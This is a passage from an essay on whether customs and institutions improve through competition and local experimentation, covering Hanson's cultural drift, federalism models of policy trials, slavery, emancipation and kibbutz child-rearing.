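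Soltis and colleagues estimated that a beneficial custom could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. A simplified calculation gives much the same answer. Suppose that groups with the custom never die out, that a fraction *e* of the other groups does so in each generation, and that all surviving groups are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows in each generation by a factor of

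1 / (1 − e)

For the custom to spread from 10 per cent of groups to 90 per cent, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. If *e* is 20 per cent, that takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. At 10 per cent, the rate that *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites from the study, it takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. These are low estimates because they assume that the custom protects a group completely. If it only halved the risk, the spread would take about 1,150 years at the median rate.

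The data show how often groups died out, but not that better customs would have saved them. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea cases reveal little about which customs selection might have favoured. Turchin adds that the clans mostly fought within the same language group. When one clan destroyed another, the customs they shared survived. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which he takes as a sign that whole cultures rarely died out there. If he is right, the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is too short for any custom that an entire people shares.

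### If the world's cultures merge

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures used to keep customs working well and has now almost stopped. In *Our Big Oops* he describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single world culture that elites dominate. He writes that cultures "hardly ever die anymore" because of health, wealth and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. If a custom took 600 years to spread by the extinction of its rivals, an economy growing at that rate would double at least thirty times in the same period.

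Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. Activists push for large changes that have little to do with what helps a culture survive, and little is left to weed out mistakes. He applies the term to customs that only large groups can vary effectively, which would include norms about marriage and ideas of what earns respect. Business practices are less exposed to drift because firms still go bankrupt. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a sign that the shared culture has become less adaptive. Differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to work. He has suggested that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, may eventually replace the dominant culture.

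In *More Fatal Conceits* he offers this as a complement to Hayek, who feared that people were losing their commitment to the morals behind capitalism but didn't explain why this was more likely now. Less variety, weaker selection and faster change would explain it, and would also put many other customs at risk, including some that Hayek didn't worry about.

One of Hanson's remedies is to let communities differ deeply, for instance in how they raise children, not just in food and festivals. Another is to return to older customs that survived stronger selection. He has also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which people choose a measurable goal and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it.

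*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reply, reconstructs his reasoning step by step and has trouble with the claim that drift is a problem. That does seem to be the weak point. If "adaptive" means that a culture leaves many successors, then a shrinking population shows that the culture is less adaptive, but not that its members live badly or treat one another worse. A couple who choose to have two children, where their grandparents had eight, may consider that a gain. One could also object that much of the change has a clear direction, with people dropping norms that made sense when life was poor and dangerous, and that this looks more like learning than drift.

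As a remedy, deeper differences between communities would give selection more variation to act on, but much of the old selection pressure came from famine, disease and war, which hardly anyone wants back. Without that pressure, separate cultures might drift in different directions. Variety would still help people who compare results deliberately, and proposals to keep communities different while AI speeds up change are also based on this hope.

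### What wins and what is right

A custom can prevail whenever groups compete and still be wicked. *The Evolution of the Market*, a discussion of Hayek's ideas, points out that if evolution has any purpose, it is replication, and that success in replicating is not an adequate reason for leaving something alone. The problem is worse if people's moral sense came from the same process, because they then seem to have no firm basis for calling anything good.

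The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, show what selection between groups can favour. They raid other peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men. No chief commands these parties, and a man's peers punish him for cowardice. About half of all deaths among Turkana men come from raids between peoples, and only about 1 per cent from violence among the Turkana. When researchers described imaginary raids to Turkana people, they strongly approved of warriors who took another people's animals. They strongly disapproved of warriors who robbed another Turkana territory, even when their own territory would have gained from it. A people with these attitudes will be good at fighting its neighbours, but its success gives those neighbours no reason to think that robbing them is right.

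A custom can also strengthen a group at the expense of some of its own members. The Nuer's victories are no evidence of whether the bridewealth rules that helped them were fair to Nuer women. Growth through births is no evidence of fairness either, since a group may grow because its women have little say in how many children they have. Births can matter more than persuasion even in a free society. In the United States, differences in birth rates did more than conversions to change the relative size of Protestant churches over the twentieth century.

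Customs that spread through group competition would not have spread as far if their results had been bad for the group's size or strength, but they might have spread just as far if their results had been cruel or unjust. Some customs of a winning group may not have helped it win. Groups win or lose as wholes, so a harmful custom can spread along with a useful one, and punishment can keep almost any rule in place as long as punishers lose little by punishing and the people they punish lose a lot.

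Hayek replied with the narrower claim that the world could not support its present population without the morals of property and trade. He argued that a return to the morals of the small band would therefore "doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death". He denied that whatever survives is good, giving the long survival of cockroaches as an example. Whitman, in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, also defends him against the charge that he thought whatever evolves is for the best.

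If Hayek was right about the facts, nearly everyone has a strong reason to be careful with those rules, whatever else they value. But his argument applies only to customs that survival depends on, and it provides no way to identify them. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* recommends the book as a plea for intellectual modesty but says it gives little guidance on how to act. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* also disputes his facts, arguing that market-liberal morality has maladaptive tendencies and that Hayek underestimated tribal goals. If that is correct, anyone guided by success in group competition would have to favour the tribal morals that Hayek feared.

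Students of cultural evolution can give a more positive answer. Groups full of thieves and shirkers tend to lose, so competition favours groups whose members practise honesty, mutual aid and restraint among themselves, which are good according to almost every moral theory. Early Christians, for instance, helped one another through scarcity and disease more than other Romans did, which improved their survival and brought in converts. This gives us some reason to expect long-lived customs to contain moral wisdom about how members of a group should treat each other, but much less reason to trust what those customs permit towards outsiders, as the Turkana raids show.

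Nozick's version does better because it rules out conquest. A community that lasts in his framework must have members who would rather stay than leave. Governments do something similar when they forbid firms to collude, so that firms have to compete for customers. But the ban on conquest and the right to leave are themselves moral rules, and Nozick didn't get them from the filter. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick had already argued, in the first two parts of his book, that a minimal state is justified and that no larger state is legitimate. People can make success a better sign of merit by limiting the ways communities can win, but they need an independent idea of fairness to decide on the limits.

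### Who can leave

When communities are selected by people leaving them, the selection reflects only the judgements of people who are able to leave. Moving costs money, and people may lose everything they have built up. The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled could not claim a share of its assets. A member thinking of leaving such a colony has to be ready to start again with almost nothing.

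Communities also have more reason to please residents who can afford to leave. Suppose a tenth of a town's residents pay half its taxes and could move tomorrow, while the rest are too poor to move. The town could lose up to half its tax revenue if it annoyed the rich residents, but it could neglect the others without losing any. An observer who counted departures would conclude that the poor were satisfied. Even people who can afford to leave need somewhere to go, and a community in Nozick's framework may turn away anyone it doesn't want.

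Other people could leave their community but can't seriously imagine doing so. Hutterite colonies have grown very fast because members have many children and few give up the faith, arguably because the colonies are isolated from outsiders. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this loyalty comes from contentment and how much from not knowing any other life. It is similarly unclear why, among more than 800 American communes over two centuries, those with more demanding rituals tended to last longer. The rituals may have bound members together, or members may have found it hard to leave something they had sacrificed so much for.

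Children don't choose their community and can't leave it for many years. Nozick admitted that this was a difficult problem. He thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he saw that their parents might think it important to keep them from hearing about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. The US Supreme Court faced the same conflict in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to keep their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling helped the Amish remain a distinct community, but it left some children less prepared to live anywhere else.

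Someone would have to enforce any remedy. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's argument that Nozick's minimal state is badly suited to this. Its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and to secure a right of exit, it has to make contested decisions about what that right involves. Kukathas concludes that a utopia of this kind is possible only without a state. But without one, it is unclear who could make a community tell its children about rival communities or let members leave.

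## The view that local variation teaches little and costs too much

In a federation, a central government can protect people's right to leave while the member states set their own policies. Cai and Treisman (2007) write in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that lawyers and judges have used Brandeis's remark about laboratories to defend American states' freedom to do this on everything from physician-assisted suicide to medical marijuana. Sceptics think the remark is too optimistic. They argue that states have little reason to run trials whose lessons everyone can use, that some trials wrong the people who live under them, and that a state's rules usually have effects beyond its borders.

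### Waiting for someone else to go first

Suppose ten states want to know whether a new way of running prisons works. A trial would cost the state that ran it 5, and the lesson would be worth 1 to each of the ten. The lesson is worth 10 in total, twice the cost of the trial, but the state that runs the trial ends up 4 worse off while the other nine gain 1 each, so no state runs it. This is *free riding on experiments*, which means waiting for others to bear the cost and risk of a trial whose lesson everyone can use. If the ten states split the cost, each would pay 0.5 and gain 1.

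The problem remains even when the lesson is more valuable. If the lesson is worth 6 to each state, any state would run the trial if it were sure that no other would, but it would gain only 1, compared with 6 if another state ran it. Suppose the states decide independently and each runs the trial with the same probability. They are indifferent between running it and waiting when the chance that another state will run it is one in six, because a one-in-six chance of gaining 6 is worth the same as a certain gain of 1. With ten states, each runs the trial about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that none does is 82 per cent. With two states, that chance is 69 per cent. Real states can reconsider every year, so the usual result is probably delay.

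Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, showed how free riding weakens the incentive to experiment for politicians who want to stay in office. A governor who waits can copy a policy that has worked elsewhere without risking blame for a failure. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* offers some evidence for this from American welfare reforms between 1978 and 2007. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, and popular governors experimented less than unpopular ones, who had less to lose from a failed trial. So states do run trials, but the timing depends partly on politicians' careers, regardless of what other states might learn.

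Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, asked when a central government would experiment more than local ones. He used a version of the *two-armed bandit*, a model of choice in which one learns about an option only when somebody tries it. In each of two periods, two regions choose between a familiar policy and a new one, where

payoff of the new policy = its lasting worth in that region + luck in that period

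Nobody can observe a policy's lasting worth directly, but a trial in one region gives evidence about the other to the extent that the two regions are alike. A region may try a policy it expects to do slightly worse than the familiar one, because it can keep the new policy if it works and drop it otherwise.

For example, suppose that lasting worth and luck each have a standard deviation of 100, and that both regions expect the new policy to be 8 worse than the old one. If nobody else is trying the policy, a region expects to gain about 24 in the second period from what it learns, so it goes ahead. If a very similar region (with a correlation of 0.9) is already trying it, a second trial adds only about 6, so the region waits. The second trial would also be worth about 3 to the neighbour, and the two gains together exceed the expected loss of 8, so a central government that counted both would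 run both trials. If the correlation is only 0.2, the second trial adds about 22 and both regions go ahead on their own.

Strumpf concluded that centralisation leads to more experimentation when localities are alike or numerous, but that the reverse can be true when there are several new policies to try. Each local government then learns more by trying something its neighbours aren't trying, so the wish to learn from others can produce parallel experimentation. The central government in his model can try only one policy at a time, because it must apply the same policy everywhere. Strumpf defended this assumption by pointing out that national policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform. Cai and Treisman note that a central government can also vary its policies by region. A health ministry could introduce a programme in only four provinces and compare the results with the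 others, without giving any province the right to govern itself.

### Experiments that neighbours can't use

Even states that do experiment may choose trials that teach their neighbours little. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modelled two districts that want somewhat different versions of a policy. Each district picks a version, then decides whether to pay for a trial that might make it work better. After both see the results, each keeps its own version or adopts the other's.

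Suppose the policy is a health scheme, and the districts disagree about what share of the costs patients should pay. District A would like 35 per cent and district B 65 per cent. In Callander and Harstad's numerical example, a trial has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what a success is worth. With those numbers, the districts would do best together if A tried about 42 per cent and B about 58 per cent, because a district whose trial failed could then adopt its neighbour's scheme without giving up much. Left to themselves, they move further apart instead, with A trying 8 per cent and B trying 92 per cent.

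Districts A and B each try a scheme the other would hate to copy, to prevent free riding. If A tried a scheme that B rather liked, B would save its money and wait for A's result. If B would hate to copy A's scheme, it has a reason to run its own trial, and the same is true for A. Both would be better off trying the schemes they prefer, but neither can hold the other to such an agreement. The distortion gets worse as the districts become more alike, until one gives up and lets the other free ride. So districts that differ somewhat can do better than nearly identical ones.

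Suppose everyone knows that the central government will later impose one of the two schemes on both districts. It will choose the scheme that worked or, if both or neither did, the one closer to what the median voter wants. A district that runs no trial may then have to adopt its neighbour's scheme, even one that failed. This gives both districts a stronger reason to experiment, so they no longer need such extreme schemes to stop each other from waiting. In the example, they try 22 and 78 per cent. Callander calls the solution a "clumsy central government", one that can't dictate much but can nudge the states in the same direction (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015).

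This remedy works only under narrow conditions. Trials must be more likely to fail than to succeed. If a neighbour will probably succeed, a district has less reason to compete, because the centre may discard the district's scheme even if it succeeds too. There must also be few districts. With ten, leaving them alone is better whenever a trial has at least a one-in-ten chance of success, and with fifty, the threshold is one in fifty. The model therefore gives little support to later harmonisation across all the American states. Payments would work better. If a district has to pay its neighbour for copying a scheme, each has a reason to develop something the other wants, and the right price produces the best joint result without any central rule. But American states pay nothing for copying one another's laws.

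These models fit prison management better than moral reform. In them, a trial is a burden that the pioneer would rather avoid, but people who found a commune or free their slaves often do so because they think it right. In the ten-state example, a state whose citizens valued acting on their convictions at more than 4 would run the trial whatever the other states did. So there may be plenty of moral experiments, but the people who run them will be unlike those who might learn from them.

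### Trials on people who never agreed

Brandeis wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory "if its citizens choose", but the enslaved people of the American South were not citizens and were given no choice. State autonomy protected slavery, since most politicians before the Civil War agreed that the federal government had no power to abolish it inside a state. Southern states later used their control over schools, elections and transport to build a system of segregation, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1896 and did not reject in public schools until 1954.

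Slavery is also evidence of how slowly people can learn from comparison. Pennsylvania began to abolish it gradually in 1780, and by 1804 every northern state had abolished it or passed a law to do so. Free and slave states then existed side by side for more than half a century, sharing a language and a constitution. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

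Some people did compare the results, but slaveholders, who had the most to lose from the comparison, could stop their neighbours from reading it. In 1857 Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, published *The Impending Crisis of the South*, which used census figures to argue that slavery had kept the South poor. He was mainly concerned with white southerners who owned no slaves, and he was hostile to Black people. Even so, a North Carolina court convicted a minister, Daniel Worth, in 1860 for circulating the book.

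The objection from rights would stand even if the lesson had spread quickly. A doctor may not test a drug on patients who have refused it, however useful the results would be to others. And nobody needed a trial to learn what slavery did to enslaved people, who could have told anyone in power who asked. On this view, some questions should not be left to local trial at all, because a failing community is wronging its people, not just exposing them to bad luck.

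Defenders of local autonomy can reply that it protected the free states too. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838, and his speeches and writings in the North made it hard to maintain that Black people were unfit for freedom. Several northern states passed laws to obstruct the capture of fugitives, and in 1854 a justice of Wisconsin's supreme court declared the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. If all the states had been forced to adopt a single rule in the 1850s, it might well have permitted slavery everywhere. Congress had passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories.

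Under segregation, the North again offered an imperfect refuge, and about six million Black southerners moved north or west between 1910 and 1970. The US Army also provided evidence when it integrated its units during the Korean War. Researchers working for the army found that integration did not make the units less effective. But the army integrated on a president's orders, so this evidence came from a national institution and did not depend on the states' autonomy.

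The reply gives a good reason to let free states resist a bad central government, but no reason to let other states practise slavery. A national minimum of rights, which states could exceed, would allow such resistance without allowing slavery. But people would have to agree on the minimum, and the framers of the American constitution could not have agreed on one that prohibited slavery. The objection from rights is therefore most convincing where people already have good reason to regard a question as settled and the central government is likely to decide it correctly.

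### Effects that cross the border

Democracy's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* points out that in a country as closely connected as the United States, a state's rules routinely affect outsiders. When California regulates car emissions, carmakers build cleaner cars for everyone because they can't afford to lose the Californian market. When Texas insists that textbooks question evolution, school boards elsewhere end up buying books that are more conservative than their residents. Lax gun laws in Virginia and Georgia affect other states because guns are easy to carry across state lines.

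These effects fall on people who had no vote on the rule and make its results harder to interpret. Suppose a state's strict gun law would cut shootings by 20 per cent if no guns came in from elsewhere, but smuggled guns undo half the effect. Anyone who compares the state with its lax neighbour will see a 10 per cent difference and underestimate what the law would do if every state adopted it. Comparing two communities is most informative when neither affects the other.

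Competition between states can distort trials in a similar way. Suppose a state raises welfare payments by $100 a month for 10,000 recipients, which costs $12 million a year. If 2,000 poor people then move to the state and claim $600 a month each, it pays another $14.4 million a year. The reform looks more than twice as expensive as it would if every state adopted it and nobody had a reason to move. Legislators who foresee this may never try it, and a state that already pays more than its neighbours may cut its payments.

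There is some evidence that this happens. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* describes an econometric study in which Jonah Gelbach found that differences in welfare payments between American states influenced where recipients moved, and that this reduced payments to the poor. The Center for the Study of Federalism says that labour and environmental regulations may also spread less when lawmakers worry that firms will leave. States also adopted lotteries partly to compete with neighbouring states, where their residents were going to buy tickets.

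Competition doesn't always lower standards, as California's car rules show, and people sometimes disagree about whether a change lowers them. In 1931 Nevada cut its residency requirement for divorce to six weeks, and profited from visitors whose own states made divorce difficult. Defenders of strict marriage laws thought Nevada was undercutting their standards for money, but it was a refuge for an unhappy wife from New York who could afford six weeks away.

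### Local trials with compulsory reporting

The main constructive reply to these criticisms is Dorf and Sabel's *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), which proposes keeping local trials but not letting communities run them in isolation. Under *democratic experimentalism*, Congress would authorise and fund trials by states and cities in areas such as welfare, job training and environmental protection. In return, those running a trial would have to declare their goals publicly, propose ways to measure progress, and improve those measures by exchanging information with others. Federal agencies would pool the results and base national standards on the best performance so far. Courts would check that trials stayed within the law and respected people's rights.

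The idea came partly from benchmarking, a practice in which some firms survey the best existing products and methods before designing a product and work out how to match them. Dorf and Sabel wanted governments to do the same. One city might combine its welfare services to suit each family, while another, worried about encouraging idleness, might offer only basic training and help with finding work. Both would have to explain their choices and agree to measures that allowed a comparison. If one did much better under similar conditions, officials in the other would need good reasons to keep their own approach, and voters could use the figures to judge those officials.

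This largely answers the argument about incentives, mainly because of the funding. In the ten-state example, a federal grant of 5 is enough to persuade a state to run the trial, and it costs each state only 0.5 in taxes. Shared goals and measures also make it harder for a state to choose a trial that nobody else can use. But reporting without funding could make matters worse. Callander and Harstad found that the more easily a district can copy its neighbour's success, the more it is tempted to wait. Published results would also give a governor's opponents proof of any failure.

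The proposal partly answers the problem of spillovers and competition. National standards can stop states from undercutting one another below a certain level. Dorf and Sabel also wanted people exposed to the side effects of a local service to help shape it. Their example is residents next to a proposed bus stop, and it's harder to see how this would work for people two states away from a gun shop. Analysts also can't learn from pooled results what would happen if every state adopted a policy at once, although they could make better estimates if states had to report how many people moved in because of the policy.

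In discussing rights, Dorf and Sabel address James Madison's worry that a few powerful people would dominate small communities. One of their answers is that citizens could challenge a practice by pointing to a place that manages without it. This would have helped against defenders of segregation who claimed that integrated schools could not function. Dorf and Sabel also argue that disadvantaged people can use such opportunities, citing studies of community policing in Chicago, where poor neighbourhoods ran the new institutions as successfully as rich ones.

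Their broader answer is less secure. They assume that cooperation usually becomes more productive when people gain a say in it, and that experiments will therefore tend to favour inclusion. They admit that this is a liberal article of faith and that servitude has often been profitable for the masters. They cite a historian's finding that slavery was never more important to Britain than in the decades around 1800, when British abolitionism was flourishing. If a state measured success by its cotton crop, the results it was required to report could favour slavery. Only the courts' protection of rights would then rule slavery out, and that protection would need a justification other than the experiments' results.

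Dorf and Sabel think that most disagreements about rights concern how to carry out principles that people already share. Local trials could help with those, for instance by showing which way of integrating schools worked best. But in 1955 the Supreme Court gave southern school boards considerable freedom over how and when to integrate, and nine years later only 1 or 2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Dorf and Sabel could fairly reply that the Court had set no measures of progress. But the main problem was that the boards opposed integration, and better reporting would probably not have changed that.

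## Do the results of moral experiments show?

A school board that opposed integration was unlikely to count a well-run integrated school as a success. But people who disagree about what counts as a good result can still learn from a trial if some results are bad by everyone's standards, or if living with a rule changes those standards. Both seem to have happened in three long trials: free labour after slavery, communal child-rearing on the Israeli kibbutz, and assisted dying in Oregon. In each case, though, people still disagreed about part of the question after decades of evidence.

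### Free labour on the plantations

The governments that freed enslaved people in the Caribbean and the American South did not know whether people would work on plantations without being whipped. Anderson treats the labour systems that followed in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments, and asks what people thought they were testing. The people in charge mostly wanted to know whether free workers would grow as much sugar, coffee or cotton as enslaved workers had.

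In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, which became Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791 and had won a decree of emancipation by 1793. Toussaint Louverture, a general who had been enslaved, issued a constitution in 1801 that abolished slavery but kept workers on the plantations in return for a share of the crop. *Accidental socialism*, a study of Haiti between 1796 and 1820, describes a state that owned most of the valuable land and tried to earn as much as it could from exports, largely to pay for its defence.

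Haiti's rulers considered free labour a success if it could support an army, while many workers wanted land of their own. Kaisary finds two conceptions of freedom behind the 1801 constitution, a conservative one from practical politics and a radical one from the experience of the slave trade and the plantation. Sugar exports fell from about 140 million pounds in 1789 to almost nothing by the mid-1820s. Exports of coffee, which small farmers could grow without a mill or a gang of labourers, were still about two-fifths of their old level.

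Gabriel recounts that the British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he introduced it in Parliament in May 1833. Booth (2023) writes in *A New System of Restraint* that abolitionists, British officials and free Jamaicans all saw the Haitian Revolution as a bloody catastrophe and agreed that abolition should be orderly. Most of the 800,000 people whom Britain freed in August 1834 therefore became "apprentices", who still owed their former owners about forty hours of unpaid work a week. This system ended in 1838, two years earlier than planned.

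British abolitionists expected wages to get more work out of people than force had. They often said they hoped freed people would become peasants, but according to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), by this they meant poorly paid plantation labourers, not people with farms of their own. Planters predicted ruin, and they were largely right about sugar. By the 1850s Jamaica's sugar exports had fallen by about 40 per cent and its coffee exports by almost 70 per cent. Emmer writes in *The Big Disappointment* that the abolitionists were dismayed, and that most had not expected so many freed people to leave the plantations.

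The American version began during the Civil War. In November 1861 the Union navy captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina, and the planters fled, leaving about 10,000 enslaved people behind. Northern abolitionists came to Port Royal to organise schools and paid work. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Port Royal Experiment*, both they and the federal government planned to judge the experiment by whether free labour could match slavery's cotton yields. After the war the same question arose across the South. Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* describes former masters who wanted a labour system as close to slavery as possible, and freed people who wanted land and independence.

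### What a smaller sugar crop meant

Exports dominated the debate partly because they are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how freed people were doing. Suppose a family that used to work 60 hours a week in a sugar field now works there for 20, spends 25 growing yams and corn on its own plot, and rests for the other 15. Customs records will show a collapse in sugar but omit the crops the family eats or sells at a local market, as well as the extra rest, which nobody puts a price on.

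Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* summarises Anderson's account of how white abolitionists interpreted the results of emancipation. They took freed people's lower output and shorter hours as signs that they were unfit for freedom, but freed people had good reasons to grow their own food, recover from injuries and spend time with their families. The abolitionists admired men who were their own bosses, but didn't recognise that freed people were trying to live by that ideal.

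American evidence allows a similar reading. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), the economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that hours of work per head among rural Black southerners fell by 28 to 37 per cent after emancipation. They thought freed people had stopped working at the pace of slaves and taken the free time that other free people took. Much of the fall came from women and children. When women left field work to look after their children and tend their own gardens and poultry, a Georgia planter denounced their withdrawal as a threat to the whole social order of the South, in a letter included in the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Land and Labor, 1866–1867*.

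A comparison between islands helps to answer the objection that this reading makes any fall in output look like freedom. According to VoxEU, Barbados and St Vincent had much the same plantation system in 1836. After emancipation, freed people in St Vincent could settle the interior and farm for themselves, but those in Barbados had no spare land, and British colonial laws kept them from moving to another island. After a short dip, Barbados exported more sugar than it had under slavery. An observer who looked only at sugar exports would have called Barbados the successful trial, although its workers had fewer alternatives to plantation work.

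The economists Dippel, Greif and Trefler extended the comparison to 14 British sugar islands between 1838 and 1913. They looked for changes outside anyone's control that made it easier for smallholders to evade the plantations. Where this happened, the authorities jailed fewer people for offences connected with coercion, and farm wages rose even as formal farm employment fell. Less coercion of smallholders could statistically explain most of the rise in wages. So a shrinking plantation workforce could mean that workers were doing better, though it took well over a century for anyone to show this with figures.

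The freed people's interpretation also needs qualification. Griffith Hughes (2003) attributes much of the departure from Jamaica's estates to coercion by the planters, so some workers may have been escaping bad employers rather than pursuing an ideal of independence. Emmer adds that, on average, former slaves neither became prosperous small farmers nor raised their incomes as free plantation workers. Observers could infer from the departures that people preferred their other options, but those options could still have been poor.

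### Why participation mattered

Outsiders could not learn from output figures what freedom was worth to the people who had just gained it. Freed people showed this largely by what they refused. In Jamaica, they bought or occupied land, and the number of Black freeholders rose from about 2,000 in 1838 to more than 50,000 by 1859. Country Studies calls the growth of free villages after emancipation "astonishing". Near Norfolk, Virginia, freed people who could clear unused land or find short-term work avoided contracts that would have bound them for a year. Elsewhere in the American South, they refused to work in gangs, and Schlager Group's *Sharecropper Contract* describes sharecropping as the compromise that followed. Each family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner part of the crop.

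Anderson concludes that in all three countries, freed people's participation partly corrected racist beliefs and brought about more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted on the strength of their moral arguments alone. She makes a related point about slavery itself in Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. She considers this very strong evidence against their claim.

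Freed people plainly changed the experiment, but it is less clear that their participation changed the verdict of those who had been judging it, including distant observers. Planters had to offer better terms because they needed workers, and they could do so without learning anything. In 1849 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle read the news from the West Indies as proof that Black people should be forced to work. Tam raises a similar doubt about Britain's earlier campaign against the slave trade, which Anderson also uses as an example of moral learning. Tam argues that enslaved people did not take part in the campaign equally or directly, and that it relied heavily on appeals to national honour.

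Nearly everyone could see that one prediction had failed. The French philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery but favoured gradual emancipation, partly because he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. In 1834 Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people on the same day, and no massacre followed. Two American abolitionists, James Thome and Horace Kimball, visited in 1837 and published what they found. *Jubilee's Experiment*, a history of the American debate over British emancipation, describes how Black and white abolitionists used the islands as evidence. Defenders of slavery could still complain about sugar production, but the fear of immediate bloodshed had become much harder to justify.

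Some results appeared much faster than others. People in Antigua knew within days that there would be no massacre. Planters could see the fall in output within a few years. Sharecropping took longer to judge. In 1867 it offered families more independence than gang labour, but PBS describes how the system later denied freed people and their descendants their rights for nearly a century. Someone who assessed it after two harvests would probably have been too optimistic.

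### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The founders of the kibbutz movement set their own standards and lived by them. A kibbutz is a community whose members originally owned everything in common and received equal shares whatever work they did. Jewish settlers founded the first in Ottoman Palestine in 1910. In most kibbutzim, children slept from infancy in children's houses with others their age and spent a few hours with their parents each afternoon. The founders hoped this would free women to work on equal terms with men, weaken the father's authority, and make the children devoted to the group.

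Visitors' reports were mixed. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who spent some weeks on a kibbutz in the 1960s, described young people in *The Children of the Dream* (1969) as hard-working and loyal to their friends, with very little delinquency, but rather flat emotionally. Whether that was a good result depended on how much a reader valued intimacy compared with solidarity. In *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) reviewed seventy years of kibbutz child care and separated questions that the early debate had treated as one, such as how children are affected by having several caregivers and by growing up in a group.

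*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) isolated the effect of sleeping communally. By then, some kibbutzim let infants sleep at home but kept the same communal care by day. The study compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months and each from a different infants' house. The two groups had similar temperaments, similar daytime care, and mothers who played with them in similar ways.

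The researchers used a standard test called the Strange Situation. The mother leaves the room twice, for three minutes each time, and observers watch how the infant reacts when she returns. A *securely attached* infant may be upset when she leaves but calms down when she returns. A *resistant* infant wants contact with her but also fights it. The raters, who did not know where each infant slept, classed 80 per cent of the infants who slept at home as secure, but only 48 per cent of those who slept communally.

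With so few infants, the size of the gap is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 20 of 25 infants and 11 of 23, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 58 percentage points. The researchers also did not randomly assign where the infants slept. They argue that self-selection was not a serious problem, because the kibbutzim that changed later were no less interested in their children. Many of them delayed because they lacked the money to enlarge family homes. The groups may therefore have differed in wealth, but they were similar in so many other respects that the researchers' interpretation is plausible.

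A founder of the movement might have rejected the test, because it measures an infant's tie to its mother, and the founders had wanted to loosen that tie. Another study, led by Sagi, compared the way 45 mothers talked about their own childhoods with their infants' behaviour in the Strange Situation. The mother's classification matched the infant's in 76 per cent of pairs where the infant slept at home, but in only 40 per cent where it slept communally. Psychologists took the lower figure as a sign of disturbance in the normal way that parents pass on their attachment patterns, but someone who thought families had too much power over children could have taken it as a sign of progress.

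The result on security is harder to explain away. If the infants had simply become independent, they should have ignored their mothers' return, but no infant in either group did. The insecure infants in the communal group wanted their mothers but couldn't be comforted by them, whereas the founders had wanted contented children who needed their parents less.

### How communal sleeping ended

Mothers had been pressing for decades before these findings to have their children at home at night, and many kibbutzim were debating the question when Sagi and colleagues began their study. The researchers chose communal-sleeping kibbutzim that had kept strictly to the practice and had not yet voted on it. All of them voted to end it between eight months and two years after the observations. By the end of the 1990s, communal sleeping had disappeared from the movement, some eighty years after it began.

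This is better evidence than the reports of contented volunteers. Many of the parents who voted had slept in children's houses themselves, so they knew the practice both as children and as parents, and they had grown up with values that favoured it. Living with it taught them things about its worth that the founders, most of whom had grown up in ordinary families, could not have known. It also gave them reason to revise the principle that a community may ask parents to sleep apart from their children for the sake of equality. The practice hadn't even delivered much equality, since women ended up concentrated in kitchens, laundries and in children's houses, where they looked after other people's children instead of their own.

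But the kibbutzim were small communities inside a country where nearly everyone else's children slept at home. Parents may have learned from experience that the founders were wrong, or they may have absorbed the family ideals of the Israelis around them. We can't tell which from the votes alone. The sleeping studies help a little, because they suggest that communal sleeping did harm that parents could have noticed.

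### Who left when everyone earned the same

Equal sharing also lasted for generations, and the economist Ran Abramitzky has studied why it weakened. Equality works as insurance, since nobody on a kibbutz becomes poor because of illness or a bad year. But it attracts people who expect to earn little and gives those who could earn more elsewhere a reason to leave. If ten members each produce 150 and ten others each produce 50, everyone receives 100. A skilled member who could earn 150 outside gains 50 by leaving. If five of them go, each remaining member's share falls to about 83, and the next skilled member to leave gains 67.

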